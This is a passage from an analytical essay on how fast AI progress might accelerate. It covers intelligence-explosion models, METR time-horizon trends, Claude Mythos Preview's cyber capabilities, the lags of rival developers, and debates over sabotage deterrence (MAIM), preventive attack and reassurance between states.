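The calculation also starts from today's rate of progress and leaves out any immediate boost from adding millions of AI researchers. Davidson and Houlden's model in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* includes this initial speed-up, along with r and the distance to the limits of software. If those limits are close, even a very fast explosion will produce little total progress.

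AI can start to speed up its own development before it has automated all the research. Cunningham and colleagues give a condition for progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips:

return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of better algorithms on capability > 1.

Cunningham and colleagues put the first term at about 1 and the last at 6.5, so the middle term has to be at least 0.15. This means a one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score for AI models, would have to raise research effort by at least 15%. Their rough estimate for the period since early 2025 is 9%, based on Anthropic staff reporting a fourfold gain in their own productivity, which is probably too high. But they think the effect is getting stronger, so the condition could be met later even though it wasn't over that period.

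### Chips, experiments and other bottlenecks

Having many more AI researchers may not help much if they have to wait for computers, because they test ideas by training and running models. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went into final training runs. Most of the rest went into experiments.

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), ask how far research labour can replace computing power. If AI researchers can make up for a shortage of chips by thinking harder and choosing better experiments, progress can keep accelerating. If every advance needs a fixed amount of both labour and computing power, the supply of chips soon limits progress. Their attempt to measure this was inconclusive. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that software alone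 could not produce an intelligence explosion if experiments have to grow in step with the largest training runs. They may not have to, because researchers can sometimes predict from small tests how a method will work at large scale.

Tasks that AI can't speed up have a similar effect. Suppose AI makes 80% of research ten times faster, while the other 20%, such as waiting for results, takes as long as before. Research as a whole becomes

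1 / (0.2 + 0.8/10) ≈ 3.6

times as fast. Even if the first 80% took no time at all, the overall speed-up would be only fivefold.

Training runs, which can take three months or more, are an obvious example. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson reply that better algorithms have made experiments and training runs more efficient. The slow 20% might therefore shrink as AI improves, though nobody knows by how much.

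Bottlenecks can also make an explosion in AI progress short-lived. If training consists of two steps that cost the same, and AI makes one of them a thousand times cheaper, the total cost falls by only about half. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help with some parts of research more than others, particularly those where a computer can quickly check whether a change worked. AI's abilities may also improve unevenly. It could improve very rapidly at mathematics and software but much more slowly in biology, where it has to wait for laboratory experiments.

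In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues more broadly that good ideas become harder to find, that bottlenecks tend to slow rapid growth, and that defenders of the hypothesis have not done enough to justify the sustained growth they assume. The estimates of r are an attempt to supply some of the missing evidence, but they are still too uncertain to settle the matter, and they describe a fully automated laboratory that nobody has yet observed.

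Software is also only one route to faster progress. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes three feedback loops, in which AI improves software, improves chip technology, or increases chip production. The two chip loops would relieve the shortage of computing power, but they would be slower and easier for outsiders to see, because designing chips and building factories takes years.

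### How short can a generation get?

Ord examines a problem with the equations behind most of these models. These equations treat improvement as continuous, although each AI system takes time to build its successor. Ord calls this delay the generation time.

An early model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff shows why it matters. Suppose AI researchers take two years to double the speed of computers. They then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the next takes six months, and so on. The total is

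2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years,

by which time the computers would be infinitely fast. This is only possible because the generation time falls towards zero. If it has any minimum, only a finite number of generations can fit into four years, and the model never reaches infinity.

Growth can be explosive even when every generation takes the same amount of time. If capability starts at 2 and each generation adds the square of the current level, the next four levels are 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million. With a generation time of three months, that growth would take one year.

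Ord thinks it very unlikely that the generation time can approach zero. Some loops are short, such as an AI rewriting the instructions that guide its own work, but each improves only a small part of the system and soon stops producing gains. In a plausible explosion, progress is at first exponential at the pace of human research. As AI takes over the work, the generation time falls and growth accelerates. When the generation time can't fall any further, growth becomes exponential again at a much higher rate, then levels off as the technology nears its limits.

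On this account, the dangerous part of a takeoff could be a smooth, temporary acceleration. Ord points out that if AI made research ten times faster and the pace then stayed constant, each year would still bring a decade of progress at human speed.

Explosive growth might also be hard to recognise in advance. Whether growth eventually explodes depends on how returns and generation times change throughout development, so a few months of data aren't enough to tell. Near the threshold for an explosion, small differences lead to very different outcomes, and measurements of AI capability are rough. Ord suggests that governments might require the leading companies to report their generation times.

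### A century in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse look beyond AI research and argue that AI able to replace human researchers would probably produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. The world's total research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the cognitive work that AI systems can do is growing more than 500 times as fast as human cognitive work.

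Total research can seem to leap even when human and AI research each grow at a steady rate, because the faster-growing part barely affects the total at first, as in Hanson's model of growth modes. Suppose humans contribute 100 units of research and AI contributes 1. If human research grows by 4% a year and AI research grows tenfold a year, the total rises from 101 to 114 after one year, 208 after two and 1,112 after three.

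MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate the pace by imagining the century after 1925 squeezed into ten years. Scientists discover nuclear fission in the middle of 1926 and test an atomic bomb about 200 days later. The Second World War lasts about seven months, and the first astronauts walk on the Moon in 1929.

Mathematics and computer science would speed up more than fields that need slow or expensive experiments, such as drug development. People would still take as long as they do now to understand a problem, negotiate or pass a law. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to a century of normal technological change in which everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. On the compressed timetable, the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum.

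## Has AI progress jumped so far?

By December 2026 AI was improving about twice as fast as it had been a few years earlier, but no public measurement showed a leap that put one developer far ahead of its rivals. The best-known measurements come from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. It measures a model's "time horizon", which is based on how long people take to do the tasks the model can do.

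### How the time horizon works

METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to AI models. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, each model attempts each task about eight times. METR then fits a curve that relates a model's chance of success to the logarithm of the time a person needs. One way to write the curve is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

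where t is the human time, h is the time horizon and b measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* therefore calls h the 50% time horizon.

If h is four hours and b is 1, the model succeeds at 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of sixteen-hour tasks. A four-hour horizon does not measure how long the model itself works, which may be only a few minutes.

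### Tenfold a year

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. Over a year, this gives growth of

2^(12/3.6) ≈ 10.

The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, public models reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers.

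Growth used to be slower. The table combines that estimate with METR's (2026) seven-month doubling time for 2019 to 2025 and two shorter-term figures from *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025).

| Period | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025 | 7 months | 3.3-fold |
| 2024 | 185 days | 3.9-fold |
| January to August 2025 | 135 days | 6.5-fold |
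| November 2026 estimate | 3.6 months | 10-fold |

The rows are not strictly comparable, because METR has changed its tasks and the trend depends somewhat on which tasks are included. But they suggest that progress has sped up without a sudden break. Greenblatt wrote in August 2025 that progress had sped up without "any very large jumps", even though companies had trained several models much larger than earlier ones.

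Smooth growth of tenfold a year leaves little time to respond. If a rival needs three years to build a defence, horizons will be a thousand times longer by the time it finishes. AI Impacts measures jumps in years of progress, which is awkward at this rate. Ten years of growth is a factor of ten billion, so an enormous leap in AI could still fall far short of AI Impacts' ten-year minimum. It makes more sense to measure jumps in AI in months of progress.

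Forecasters have predicted some of this progress. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the longest time horizon would be 24 hours by the end of the year. Less than two months later, METR estimated about 12 hours for a new model, Claude Opus 4.6. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called the January forecasts for software much too conservative. November's figure of 27 hours is close to the original guess, but the comparison is loose because the tasks changed.

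### What the tasks leave out

The growth rate is better established than the horizons. METR's estimate of Opus 4.6's horizon had a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, and METR had timed people on only five of its 31 longest tasks. METR (2026) estimated in March that correcting for errors in task lengths might cut the best models' horizons by about 30%. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, while the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The doubling time could still be wrong if the people METR timed on harder tasks were more skilled, a possible bias that remains untested.

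Equal multiples of the horizon also don't represent equal gains in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people between two and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains. A model could pass through the two-to-30-minute range quickly and appear to jump. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues more broadly that no existing scale of AI ability has units of equal size, so nobody can say whether a given gain was large or small.

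Most of the tasks also have answers that a computer can check. METR added some that require more judgement, such as designing new tests for AI models, but its staff considered none of the AI-designed tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

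*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared time horizons extrapolated from METR's data with figures OpenAI and Google published about AI use inside their companies. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Tenfold growth on METR's tasks is therefore a poor guide to how quickly AI is taking over whole jobs, including that of AI researcher.

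### Claude Mythos Preview

Hacking is the strongest candidate for a jump in AI progress. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave it only to selected organisations, so that they could repair their software before attackers had anything similar. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) treats finding flaws and exploiting them as separate skills. An attacker who has found a flaw still has to work out how to use it to crash or control the program.

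Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests, mostly of exploiting flaws, into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, from the same month, was about three months ahead of the trend, so Mythos Preview led its nearest public rival by only about four months.

Some people thought Mythos Preview had no lead at all. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reported outside tests in which a related model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, seemed just as good at both skills. Epoch AI attributes much of the confusion over GPT-5.5 to tests of an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview and to tests too easy to separate the two models.

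The gain in finding flaws is less clear. Serious flaws recorded at 21 organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models, so the organisations may have found more flaws mainly because they searched more. The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, had already checked it with other AI tools, and Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw that those tools had missed.

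Even the seven months may not require a new explanation. Mowshowitz argues in *Claude Mythos #3* that Mythos was on trend given its size and the time that had passed, though Anthropic's renewed ability to build larger models was itself close to a break in the trend. Mowshowitz adds that the model crossed a threshold beyond which AI hacking became frightening. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the UK's AI Security Institute similarly found "a step up" in a field that was already improving rapidly.

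### How a steady rise can look like a jump

A cyberattack may need many steps, and one failure can ruin it. Suppose an attack has 20 steps, each with the same chance of failure, and each new model halves that chance.

| Model | Chance of failing a step | Chance of completing all 20 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 20% | 1% |
| Second | 10% | 12% |
| Third | 5% | 36% |
| Fourth | 2.5% | 60% |
| Fifth | 1.25% | 78% |

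The models improve at a steady rate, but if only completed attacks are counted, the first almost never succeeds and the fourth succeeds most of the time. Mythos Preview completed one of the institute's simulated attacks, "Cooling Tower", in three of ten attempts, while every other model failed all ten times. The earlier models may not have been far behind, even though the result looks like a sudden leap, because a model with a true success rate of 10% would fail ten times in a row about 35% of the time.

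AI's 2026 results in mathematics pose a similar problem. Retraction Watch reported in October that OpenAI had posted 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with AI followed in November. Mathematicians give little credit for a proof with a hole, so a model that gets most steps right may have nothing to show until it gets nearly all of them right.

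These results show that AI has reached a very high level, but not how abruptly it got there. Mowshowitz reports in *New Math from OpenAI* that the company gave its model about 4,000 problems, which means the model solved or made progress on about 9% of them. Running earlier models on the same list would show whether that share rose gradually or all at once. A gradual rise seems more likely for now, because METR's trend is fairly smooth in software, another field where computers can check the answers. But the effect on a mathematician or a company with insecure software is sudden either way.

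### How far behind are the rivals?

A jump in AI capability gives a developer a strategic advantage only while its competitors lack that capability. In October 2026 the leading companies had models of similar ability. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166 on Epoch AI's general index, against 169 for the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Google had gained nine points since releasing a model in early September, but it had only caught up with abilities its competitors already had.

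The next group is open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) compares the best of them in cybersecurity, the Chinese model GLM-5.3, with earlier closed models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) makes the same comparison on a general index, counting the days since a public closed model first reached each open model's score.

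| Open-weight model | Area | Its score | Best closed score | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 (China) | Cybersecurity | 160 | 171 | 6 to 7 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (China) | General | 337 | 368 | 93 days |
| Amazon Ergo (US) | General | 323 | 368 | 177 days |

Raschka finds that several leading open-weight models released since 2024 were roughly two to six months behind the leader when they came out. But the same lag means a larger gap in ability when progress is faster. If time horizons double every seven months, a model three months behind has a horizon about three-quarters as long as the leader's. If they double every 3.6 months, its horizon is only a little over half as long.

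The spread of hacking ability suggests how much such a lead is worth. GLM-5.3 scores slightly below Mythos Preview on Epoch AI's index. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a controlled test in which GLM-5.3 studied repairs that had not yet reached users and built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, had argued that little seemed to have changed in the month after GLM-5.3's release, and that even an accidental release of Mythos would have looked more like "an acceleration" than "a step change in risk". After a wave of serious flaws emerged in October, Lambert largely kept this view but was nervous about it.

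China is much further behind in computing power than in models. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates from satellite images of cooling equipment that one of China's largest AI data centres has the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a 90% interval from 36,000 to 141,000. Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest, has about 14 times as much, and Cottier and Bye expect the Chinese site to remain far behind it until at least 2028. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China.

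Despite a shortage of chips, Chinese developers have stayed within months of the leaders, perhaps because matching an existing model takes less computing power than building the first one. The shortage could hurt them more if AI takes over AI research, since developers with more chips could then run more AI researchers.

### What outsiders cannot see

All these lags are counted from a model's public release, and Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Amazon Ergo's lag of 177 days, for example, starts from the release of Claude Fable 5 in June. But Anthropic had been sharing Mythos Preview with selected organisations since 7 April. If that model would have scored as well as Fable 5, Ergo was about eight months behind.

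Anthropic let METR look inside the company in October 2026. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's result that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval from about 1.3 to three times, and that AI's own work probably caused most of the acceleration. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.

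dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos, followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate, fits the data quite well. METR's analysis is evidence against a jump with no change in pace, but a jump combined with faster progress is harder to rule out.

### What each side of the takeoff debate can claim

The public record so far favors people who expect a gradual takeoff. As Christiano predicted, companies sold a long series of weaker systems before today's, and competitors have usually matched each advance within months. The best candidate for a sudden jump equals about seven months of progress. Even the speed-up at Anthropic fits Christiano's expectation that AI would be mediocre at improving itself before it was great at it.

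Yudkowsky's side can reply that the record stops before the stage that most worries them, when AI does nearly all the research. Smooth progress up to that point can't show what happens afterwards. The thresholds in hacking and mathematics also support the claim that a modest improvement can have a sudden effect.

A dangerous lead could also grow without any sudden jump in progress. Suppose a company is three months ahead and its research starts to run twice as fast as its rival's. After a year it will be 15 months ahead, measured at the rival's pace. Publicly visible lags have not widened this way since 2024, but a widening would take time to show up in them if the leader stopped releasing its best models.

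## Do fears of an AI jump justify sabotage or preventive attack?

If one country's AI research got far ahead of everyone else's, its rivals could hack the computers that train its models, or cut off their power, instead of surrendering or going to war. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a system of deterrence based on this possibility, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The United States and China would each know that the other would sabotage any attempt to dominate the world through AI, so neither would try.

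MAIM's name recalls mutual assured destruction, in which a state threatens to retaliate after a nuclear attack. Under MAIM, a state threatens to sabotage a project that has harmed nobody yet, because of what it might produce. That makes the sabotage preventive, like most strikes in Liu's dark forest, but it is much milder because it wrecks computers instead of a civilisation and the two sides can still talk afterwards.

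### What the threat requires

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without human help. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, call this the most plausible path to AI dominance. A state that started a recursion might leap to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks, while a rival only months behind still relied on human researchers. But Hendrycks and colleagues' worry does not depend on such a leap, because they think a recursion that fell short of it could still put one state well ahead of the others.

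A state that detected a recursion would respond in stages. *Refining MAIM* (2025), a critique from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes an escalation ladder that runs from covert sabotage through open cyberattacks and physical strikes to attacks on targets unrelated to AI. Starting with covert sabotage gives the other side a chance to back down.

For a threat of sabotage to deter a rival, each state has to see how far the other's AI project has advanced, and both have to know which step would trigger sabotage. The saboteur must be able to disable the project, and the two sides must keep the exchange from growing into a war. One proposal for limiting escalation is to build data centres in the countryside, where a strike would kill few civilians.

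Large data centres are easy to find, but it is hard to tell what happens inside them. In a chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), produced with the research organisation RAND, Miles Brundage writes that governments can already estimate roughly how much computing power others have. He doubts that outside signals alone could show whether a data centre is doing civilian or military work. Better algorithms also let a developer do more with the same chips, and satellite images cannot show that improvement. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues that MAIM's inventors understate this difficulty.

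It is also hard to say where MAIM's red line lies. Wildeford points out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that nuclear deterrence has an obvious one, because everyone can recognise a nuclear attack. MIRI argues that if a recursion produced superintelligence within days, rivals might learn of it too late. It also argues that if AI took over research gradually, no single step would look like the moment to attack, and a state could creep past the line.

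Hendrycks and Khoja reply that, in most projections, getting from recursion to superintelligence would take months to years. They add that a vague red line can still deter. The United States has never said exactly which cyberattacks on its power grid would bring a military response, and no rival has taken the grid down.

A rival's chance to sabotage a recursion depends heavily on how long the recursion takes. If the rival needs two months to detect it and another month to decide and act, a recursion lasting a year leaves nine months for sabotage, while one lasting three weeks ends before the rival detects it. So MAIM seems to work best against a change that is sharp enough to recognise but slow enough to interrupt. The table compares a sudden leap with steady progress.

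| Requirement | AI leaps ahead within weeks | AI advances steadily for years |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing the rival's progress | Very little time to detect it | More time, but no single revealing event |
| Agreeing on a red line | Easier to define, but perhaps too late to use | Easy to creep past |
| Disabling the project | Works only if the saboteur has prepared in advance | One attack may bring only a delay |
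| Limiting escalation | Pressure to strike hard at once | Time for warnings and talks |

### Can sabotage do more than delay?

Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11% of the machines it could have reached, according to MIRI. If a similar attack destroyed 11% of a project's chips, and progress were proportional to the number of chips, a twelve-month project would take about 13.5 months. In the war games MIRI describes, the United States and China often secretly sabotaged each other's AI projects, and both projects continued more slowly. Hendrycks and Khoja think a determined state could do more, because AI hardware supply chains are so fragile that a powerful country could block them for months or years.

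Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, raise a more basic objection. A state that halts its project to avoid sabotage loses the project anyway, so it has little reason to halt. Let V be the value of success, s the chance that sabotage works, and L whatever the state would lose from the attack besides the project. Leaving aside the cost of running the project, the state carries on if

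(1 − s)V > sL.

If L is zero, no s below 100% deters the state. If V is 100 and sabotage works 80% of the time, L has to be more than 25 to deter it. The saboteur may therefore have to threaten things unrelated to AI, and MIRI warns that this is far more likely to escalate out of control.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even if a rival continues its project. Threats against recursive self-improvement could push the rival towards less risky methods, and defending the project would use up the rival's money and time. This defence is reasonable, but it is a much weaker claim than the original proposal, in which the fear of sabotage stops anyone from trying.

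The formula does not include speed. A state pursuing a large prize will risk sabotage whether it expects to win it in a month or over ten years.

### Racing as a provocation

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) address Americans who want a national project to build superintelligence before China does. For the sake of argument, they accept the main assumption behind such a race, that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. Rivals who believed this would see the project as a threat to their existence and have reason to attack it before it was finished.

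Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to avoid this danger. The rivals might not realise what superintelligence could do, but then they wouldn't be racing, and the United States would have no reason to race either. The project might stay secret, which is unlikely because it needs so much electricity and hardware. Or the rivals might expect to win, in which case the race is close and nobody has time for safety. Spying doesn't remove the danger either, because the American lead disappears if China can steal the results, and China has more reason to attack if it can't.

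On their account, a decisive advantage requires "an extremely rapid or discontinuous leap" in military capability. If progress were gradual, other states would keep up, or would notice the leader's growing lead in time to interfere. But that interference is the danger in question, since rivals might attack before a slow, visible lead became decisive. The argument therefore depends on a leap to make the advantage worth racing for, but not to make an attack likely. Rivals must also expect the leap, because a state will not bomb a project if it doesn't recognize the project's importance.

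Even a state that cared only about its own survival might race. Katzke and Futerman imagine that the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence it builds. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build one. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so it builds. Their example leaves out the risk of war. If racing also brought a 15% chance of a catastrophic attack, the total risk of racing would be 1 − 0.9 × 0.85, or 23.5%, and holding back would be safer at 20%.

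They conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, another name for the stag hunt. In their illustration, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state and a race is worth 1 to each. A state that races alone gets 2, and the one it leaves behind gets 0. If h is the chance that the other side holds back, restraint is better when

10h > 2h + (1 − h),

which means h only has to exceed 11%. By contrast, RAND's *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* models the race as a game in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Raising the value of racing alone from 2 to 12 is enough to turn the first game into the second. The disagreement therefore comes down to how much a lone winner would gain after allowing for war, loss of control and the danger that whoever ran the project would seize power at home. Nobody has measured any of these, and the low threshold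 of 11% reflects the numbers Katzke and Futerman chose.

### Would an AI lead defeat nuclear weapons?

Fearon, whose bargaining model explains why a declining state might attack a rising one, doubts that advanced AI would give a state a decisive advantage to fight over. In his chapter of the Perry World House volume, he gives the example of North Korea, which has a tiny economy, 2% of China's population and 7% of America's, but is very hard to invade because it has nuclear weapons. To overcome a nuclear-armed rival, a state with advanced AI would need either to destroy all the rival's weapons in one strike or to build a nearly perfect defence.

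The arithmetic of a disarming strike is unforgiving. If a country has 100 hidden warheads and the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each, the chance of destroying them all is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%.

Even if an attack had a 99.9% chance of disabling each warhead, the chance of disabling all of them would be only 90%, which leaves a one in ten chance of losing at least one city. Fearon adds that nobody could test such an attack beforehand, so even a very capable AI would struggle to estimate the odds. The calculation assumes that each warhead is disabled independently of the others, but a cyberattack on the network that commands them might disable them all at once. Fearon expects such an effect to be temporary, and thinks states can protect themselves by isolating these networks more thoroughly from outside systems.

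A threatened state could also use decoys or smuggle warheads into its enemy's territory in advance. Fearon cites a suggestion that the United States and Russia could hide missile submarines in Lake Superior and Lake Baikal. Some of these measures would be dangerous in themselves, and he accepts that a new arms race might follow.

The speed of a jump does matter here because countermeasures take time, but the attacker faces delays too. AI might design a new submarine detector in a month, but building and installing it might take three years. A rival that noticed within the first year and needed two years to respond would be just in time. To defeat deterrence, a jump would have to speed up factories and military training as well as research. The attacker would also benefit if the rival noticed late, as Russia did with Japan's reserves.

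Fearon also objects to how people argue about superintelligence. If writers can assume it has any power that physics allows, the only rational policy is to destroy all AI research everywhere, immediately and by force if necessary. Liu's technological explosion leads to much the same policy.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, reply that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable. Viruses were hard to conceive of before modern medicine, yet biological weapons turned out to be a real danger. They are right that Fearon's difficulty in defining superintelligence is no evidence that it won't arrive. But a danger we can't imagine has no known probability, and justifying an attack requires more than a possibility, as in Ou's model.

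Fearon's argument is less reassuring for countries without nuclear weapons. He also concedes that an early lead in AI could help a state seize limited territory, and mentions a Chinese attack on Taiwan as a case where better targeting might matter.

### How likely is an attack?

Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that fear of superintelligence would start a war. Policymakers have no experience of superintelligence and may dismiss it as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not stop a rival's programme. Bombing the rival's data centres might, but both leading AI powers have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either risking nuclear war to stop what looks like harmless research.

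Disbelief in an AI jump protects against war today, but Rendall and colleagues don't find this entirely reassuring. The United States risked nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis, and a state might do so again to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage. They think this would be especially likely if the rival's AI systems were visibly going through an intelligence explosion, so the disbelief could disappear quickly at the worst moment. A crisis over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, could also turn into a war more easily if both sides thought they were in an AI race.

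The deterrence argument's first premise, as listed in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, is that China expects to lose almost all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. China's public behaviour gives little sign of this. According to Rendall and colleagues, China is not obviously talking or acting as if it were trying to develop superintelligence first, and neither country has imposed the secrecy of the nuclear arms race. They warn that American talk of a race could still push China into one.

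Karl Mueller, a political scientist at RAND, suggests in another chapter of the Perry World House volume that China might prefer to let American companies do the expensive early work and then copy them. A state that expects to catch up this way has more reason to spy on the leading country than to bomb it. Mueller also argues that the actual speed of AI progress matters less for deterrence than what leaders believe about it. Leaders might attack because of a false alarm, but they will not attack over a jump they don't believe is happening.

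*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND study by Burdette and Demelash, examines what makes such attacks more or less tempting. Another version of the study, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, considers three scenarios and concludes that the probability of war is low. It finds an attack relatively more likely when a state wants to keep a monopoly on human-level AI than when its rival wants to prevent that monopoly.

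That result fits the bargaining model. A state that already has a monopoly may be strong enough to win, and it knows that its advantage is real, while its rival fears something that doesn't exist yet. The monopolist has a motive to attack even if no one else makes a sudden jump, because ordinary catching up would end its monopoly. But the United States did not attack the Soviet Union during its nuclear monopoly, so the motive is far from decisive.

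### Reassuring the rival

A country ahead in AI can also try to make its lead less frightening. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could persuade other countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival.

They identify two obstacles. One is a version of the commitment problem, because a promise that binds the United States today may mean little once AI has made the country much stronger. A trillion-dollar penalty would be enormous now but might look trivial after years of explosive growth. The other is that intentions change. A new president may want different things, and so may the same president once domination becomes possible.

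One type of commitment makes a promise more damaging to break, for instance by making it public so that voters and allies would notice a breach. Patell and Guest doubt that this would be enough on its own, because American voters might not punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary. A stronger type makes the threatening act difficult or impossible to carry out. Patell and Guest also consider writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how AI models should behave. Some of their other ideas depend on technology that nobody has built.

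Complete reassurance may be out of reach, but it may also be unnecessary. An adversary has to believe that AI can produce a decisive advantage, that the United States is on course to get it, and that the United States would then use it to crush others. If it thinks the first is 50% likely, the second 50% likely given the first, and the third 60% likely given both, the overall danger is

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 15%.

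Lowering only the last figure to 20% reduces the danger to 5%, which is enough to prevent an attack if the adversary would strike only above 10%. An adversary that expects to catch up later needs reassurance only until it does, so restraint is easiest when the expected lead is uncertain or temporary. A sudden jump would make restraint harder by leaving less time to build trust, but a large lead gained slowly would create the same problem of broken promises.

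Reassurance can conflict with defence. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid protecting their AI projects so heavily that rivals see it as preparation for a bid for dominance. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends making the American AI industry more resilient and preparing to counter AI-enabled weapons, whatever course the technology takes. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* also proposes resilience, together with mutual restraint and assurance, as an alternative to MAIM. These proposals would reduce the gains from sabotage, which helps if the danger is a mistaken attack but is harmful if sabotage is the only way to stop a reckless project.

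On the evidence so far, fear of a jump gives governments good reason to watch one another's AI projects and prepare for a possible recursion, but a much weaker reason to attack. An attacker would need to know that a recursion had begun, know that it was likely to produce a decisive advantage, and be able to stop it without starting a nuclear war. Public evidence in late 2026 did not come close to supporting all three conditions.

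### Proposals to slow the approach

The American government had taken no consistent position by late 2026. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump as saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", but also note that the United States had repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports, allowing China to buy Nvidia's powerful H200 chips under certain conditions. Others have proposed international limits on superintelligence or a worldwide moratorium. Rendall and colleagues warn that as algorithms improve, people may eventually build superintelligence on widely available hardware, which would make such agreements hard to enforce.

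Some of the pressure to slow down came from AI companies' own employees. In July 2026, more than 1,100 of them signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the American government to support international work on ways to control the pace of automated AI development.

That November, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Leading developers would have to assess the risks of their models, submit the models to outside testing and admit evaluators into their laboratories. The government could block dangerous training runs. A company with a much stronger new model would also wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using it to help build the next one. Amodei does not support a general pause.

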